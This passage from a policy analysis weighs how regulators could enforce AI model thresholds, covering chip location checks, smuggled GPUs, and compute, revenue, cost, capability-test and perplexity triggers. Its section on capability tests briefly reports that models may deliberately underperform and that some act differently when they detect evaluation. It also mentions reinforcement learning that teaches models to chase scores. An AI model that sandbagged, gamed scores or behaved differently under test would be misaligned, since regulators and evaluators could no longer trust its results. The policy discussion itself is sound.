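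Delay may bother buyers more than price. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the November rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed proper checks. But he said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. A location check could help honest buyers in countries under suspicion get chips faster.

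Some buyers may still switch to Huawei's Ascend chips. Switching from Nvidia to AMD wouldn't avoid the Act, which would apply to both companies' covered chips. No one has measured how many sales American companies would lose. Sales lost to Huawei would also make compute thresholds harder to enforce, because the regulator would have no Nvidia record of training on Ascend chips.

### Which chips would be covered, and when

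Almost every AI chip now in use was sold without any requirement to verify its location. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia hasn't published the mix of models. They would make up about 0.6% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's estimate of world capacity if they were all H100s, or about 1.5% if they were all B200s.

Many more chips could support a check if their owners wanted one. *The Chip Security Act*, the American Innovation paper, argues that an update could in principle reach chips that Nvidia has already exported. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes a former Intel engineer who expects the update to be fairly easy to write. These claims may be compatible with the doubts about the H100's security, which concern how far a regulator could trust the chip's reply. An update might be good enough for an H100 whose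 owner is honest but provide poor evidence against a dishonest owner.

Old chips won't disappear soon. A study cited by Avellar and Grunewald found that a US computing centre replaced only about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100s and H100s a year because of faults. At that rate, about 98% would still be working after five years. Chips in large training clusters probably wear out faster. Owners also retire working chips when newer ones are cheaper to run, but some of the retired chips will be sold second-hand.

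New sales will change the share of computing capacity that has a trusted location feature much faster than breakdowns will. Suppose every new chip had the feature from tomorrow and the world's capacity doubled every year. The share without it would fall to a half after one year and an eighth after three. This is optimistic, because the Act would allow a year for the rules and cover only exports and transfers abroad. The older chips would also still have nearly the same total capacity as today.

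Chips of unknown origin will be the last to be covered, because each proposal starts with a known owner. The register has to list a name, someone has to connect the chip and install the software for the location check, and an inspector has to know which building to visit to examine the log. The owner of a diverted chip has a strong incentive to refuse to cooperate.

Regulators will be able to infer more from a refusal as time passes. If a chip is required to reply every week and stops, its registered owner has to explain why. A smuggled H100 from 2024 was never required to reply, so a regulator can't infer anything when it doesn't. By Epoch AI's medians, about two-thirds of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 predate Blackwell, so they lack the attestation that Fleet Intelligence uses. Together they have the capacity of roughly 290,000 H100s, and those that still work in 2029 will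 be as able to train a large model as they are now.

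## Would a different trigger be easier to enforce?

Company revenue is much easier to check than training compute when hardware records are missing, but it provides almost no information about a particular model. Capability tests and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, come closer to what lawmakers care about. Neither depends on chip records, but a regulator can use them only once the model exists and only with access to it. Training cost has most of the same problems as compute.

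| Trigger | Who measures it | Can outsiders check it without chip records? | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Partly, from the model's size and training data | As an estimate |
| Revenue | The company and its auditors | Yes, if it has audited accounts | Yes |
| Research spending | The company and its auditors | Mostly, but the company decides what counts as AI research | Yes |
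| Training cost | The developer | Seldom | As an estimate |
| Capability tests | Anyone with access to the model | Yes | No |
| Perplexity | The developer, on text it chooses | Yes, with the pre-trained model and a shared text | As a forecast |

### Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a guide for policymakers from the AI developer Cohere, warns that developers may limit their training compute to stay below a threshold and improve their models in other ways. It also says that nobody has settled how to count operations when several parties work on a model or own the hardware that trains it. The guide draws on a 2024 essay about the limits of compute thresholds by Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research arm.

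A developer that uses less compute can truthfully declare a lower figure, so better inspection wouldn't help. That objection concerns which models the law should cover. Divided ownership of the hardware is closer to the problem of missing records, but a developer can avoid that difficulty by using the architecture-based estimate.

Cohere suggests using several measures together and replacing fixed thresholds with moving ones, such as a score in the top percentiles on regularly updated tests.

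Erben and colleagues concede that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one, but they argue that the other measures do worse on the qualities a regulator needs. Their argument is good for developers with complete cloud bills but weaker for those with undocumented chips.

### Revenue and research spending

Revenue comes from customers, and auditors and tax authorities already check it for other reasons. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, citing the company's share prospectus. OpenAI is not listed and publishes no accounts, but press reports put its revenue for the quarter at about $10 billion. Even if those reports were ten times too high, OpenAI would have earned $1 billion in three months, twice California's annual threshold of $500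 million, and no outside estimate of training compute has that much room for error.

A revenue trigger is weak because a company's revenue does not reliably indicate how powerful its models are. DeepSeek gives its weights away, so its sales may be a poor guide to what it trains. A private company abroad may also publish no accounts that a regulator would trust, and this is probably more common among companies with diverted chips.

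A threshold based on research spending, such as the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion over three years, would catch a well-funded developer with few customers. But a company has to divide its costs between AI research and everything else. If it spent $3 billion on chips that served both its own research and its customers, it would exceed the threshold if it assigned 40% of that cost to research, but not if it assigned 30%. Zalando had much the same difficulty separating one group of users from another.

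### Training cost

New York's original law had a second test of $100 million in compute costs. The best argument for such a test is that other companies' books also record the spending. If a developer rents all its chips, the cloud bills show the cost directly, but they also show the chip-hours, so a regulator that has the bills can calculate the compute without using the cost.

Without the bills, a training run's cost is harder to establish than its compute, because someone has to estimate the chip-hours and then choose an hourly price. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. That costs $140 million at $2 an hour, above New York's old limit, and $70 million at $1 an hour, below it.

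If the developer owns its chips, the cost of a training run also depends on how many years it spreads their price over. Megaspeed's imports imply an average price of about $34,000 per chip, so the 32,500 H100s needed for a 90-day run of that size would cost $1.1 billion. The run's share of that is about $135 million if the developer spreads the price over two years, and about $68 million over four.

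Prices also change with demand. According to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*, Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter because it had to pay a premium for computing hardware. Two identical training runs could therefore fall on opposite sides of a cost threshold if one developer bought its chips during a shortage.

### Capability tests

A regulator can run a capability test itself. The test also still works as training methods improve, whereas a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models each year.

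Individual tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score, though. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1, released in 2025, scored 90.2%. A model can hardly score above 93% without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A legal threshold of 90% on that exam would soon have covered almost every serious model. The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem by combining many tests into one score, but someone has to keep adding harder tests, and a developer near the threshold could dispute each choice of test.

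A model may also score below its real ability on purpose, so a low score is much weaker evidence than a high one.

Models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in a test than in comparable real use. This suggests that test results can differ a lot from what a model does elsewhere, but the study concerned safe behaviour, so it isn't evidence that models hide their abilities.

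Tests would therefore work better for bringing a model under the rules than for exempting one. They also come too late for a duty that starts before training, such as the EU's notice period.

### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate its loss, a researcher takes the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next in a text, and averages their negative logarithms:

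loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower is better for both. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

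In November 2026, Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they called perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for thresholds. The proposal is for shared limits on development, and lawmakers would need to adapt it before it could trigger legal duties.

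Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed OpenAI's, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pre-training, and reinforcement learning can then make the model far more capable without changing the figure. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists Kaplan's examples, which set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

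| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) notes that the scores are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic used different test settings. But Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

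Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity misses progress outside pre-training. Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate perplexity, and that limiting only pre-training would push them towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Regulators would then have good reason to cover a model with low loss, but not to exempt one because its loss is high.

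At present each developer controls the whole measurement. OpenAI measured its losses on its own internal code, and Anthropic used different data, so the two companies' figures can't be compared directly. The way a developer divides text into tokens also affects the average loss. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.9 per token, and the one that splits it into 800 has an average of 1.125.

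A regulator could fix much of this by keeping a private text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. The test would also take little compute. Running 10 million tokens through a model with 49 billion active parameters, as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro has, takes about 10^18 operations, or roughly 41 minutes on one H100 at 40% utilisation. Reconstructing a training run from incomplete logs would take far more effort.

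The regulator would still need the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which developers of closed models don't release, and would have to confirm that it had received the right version. Any choice of text also favours some models. OpenAI concedes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to what they could do, because of the data it trained them on.

Perplexity still has supporters as an addition to compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, who considers it a clear improvement on compute alone because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity trigger would have treated those two models as nearly equal,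 which seems a worse failure than any in the compute count.

### Would raising the EU threshold to 10^26 help?

Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU's systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly afterwards. This fits their view that a threshold should cover only the ten to twenty most advanced models.

A higher threshold wouldn't be easier to measure against. If the threshold were 10^26, a 30% margin would put declared figures from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26 in doubt, a range just as wide relative to the threshold as the current one. Disputes would become rarer only if fewer models fell within that range.

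Raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would probably make it easier to enforce, for now, on developers with chips of uncertain origin. The highest chip count in DePue's ranges for the Chinese models that matched Blackwell is 8,000. If each chip has the power of 2.5 H100s, they could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and DePue's best estimates are far lower. V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is 3% below the old threshold but would be about a tenth of the new one, so nobody would need to settle whether post-training took it over the line. The drawback is that the EU would no longer presume that any of these models poses systemic risk.

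The disputes might move to other companies. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed higher figures, so a regulator relying on their estimates might have wrongly placed some of these models above a 10^26 FLOP threshold.

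In the same forecast, 165 models exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028 and 81 of them exceed 10^26, which leaves 84 in between. If those 84 are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 23 would fall in any range as wide as the one the 30% margin creates, so there is little reason to expect a lasting fall in borderline cases. Also, 81 models is already several times the number that Erben and colleagues want to single out.

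Anthropic wants to lower the American threshold. It called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

### Combining triggers

California and New York already combine compute with revenue, but their heavier duties apply only to companies above both thresholds, so a doubtful compute figure matters just as much. Anthropic's quarterly revenue is more than thirty times the annual threshold, yet California requires no transparency report for any Anthropic model trained with less than 10^26 operations. South Korea's three conditions must also all be met, so a developer can dispute any one of them.

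An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the rule. Suppose a regulator has a 50% chance of proving that a dangerous model meets the compute trigger, a 60% chance for revenue and a 70% chance for a capability test. Suppose also that each trigger wrongly catches 5% of harmless models and that the errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
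| Compute alone | 50% | 5% |
| All three triggers | 21% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 65% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 94% | 14% |

Requiring any two of the criteria does better than compute alone on both counts. The gain would be smaller in practice because the criteria's errors would overlap, since large companies tend to have both high revenue and capable models. But the compute figure alone would no longer determine whether a developer is covered, so a developer would gain less by leaving chips out of it.

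IT之家 reports that Kaplan also wants a mixture of capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors based at the companies. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly argues that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as model performance. AI's share of research would be very hard to check from outside, because the evidence is in a company's own working records. The auditors seem more useful for enforcement, since they could read the chip logs as well.

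Combining triggers reduces legal certainty. A developer can estimate its compute and look up last year's revenue before it starts training, but it can't know how the model will score. Under the any-two rule, a small company planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP wouldn't know whether the law covered it until it had paid for the run. A percentile threshold would be even less certain, because a model's legal status could change when a competitor released a better one. More triggers also mean more definitions for courts to interpret and more grounds for appeal.

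Using different triggers for different duties would limit that drawback. A regulator could use revenue or research spending to decide which companies must keep chip logs and report the compute of their largest models, including models below the threshold. Those duties are light enough to impose on a company that turns out to have no dangerous models, and they would give the regulator compute figures for models just below the threshold, which the EU now gets only on request. Compute would still trigger the heavier duties automatically. A high test score could also trigger them, but only from the date of the regulator's decision, as with the EU's Annex XIII designations, so that no developer would break a rule it couldn't have known applied.

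Anthropic proposes a simpler combination, a 10^25 compute threshold that applies only to large developers. A company could work out before training whether it meets both conditions. The rule would not cover a small developer with a few thousand diverted chips, however capable its model.
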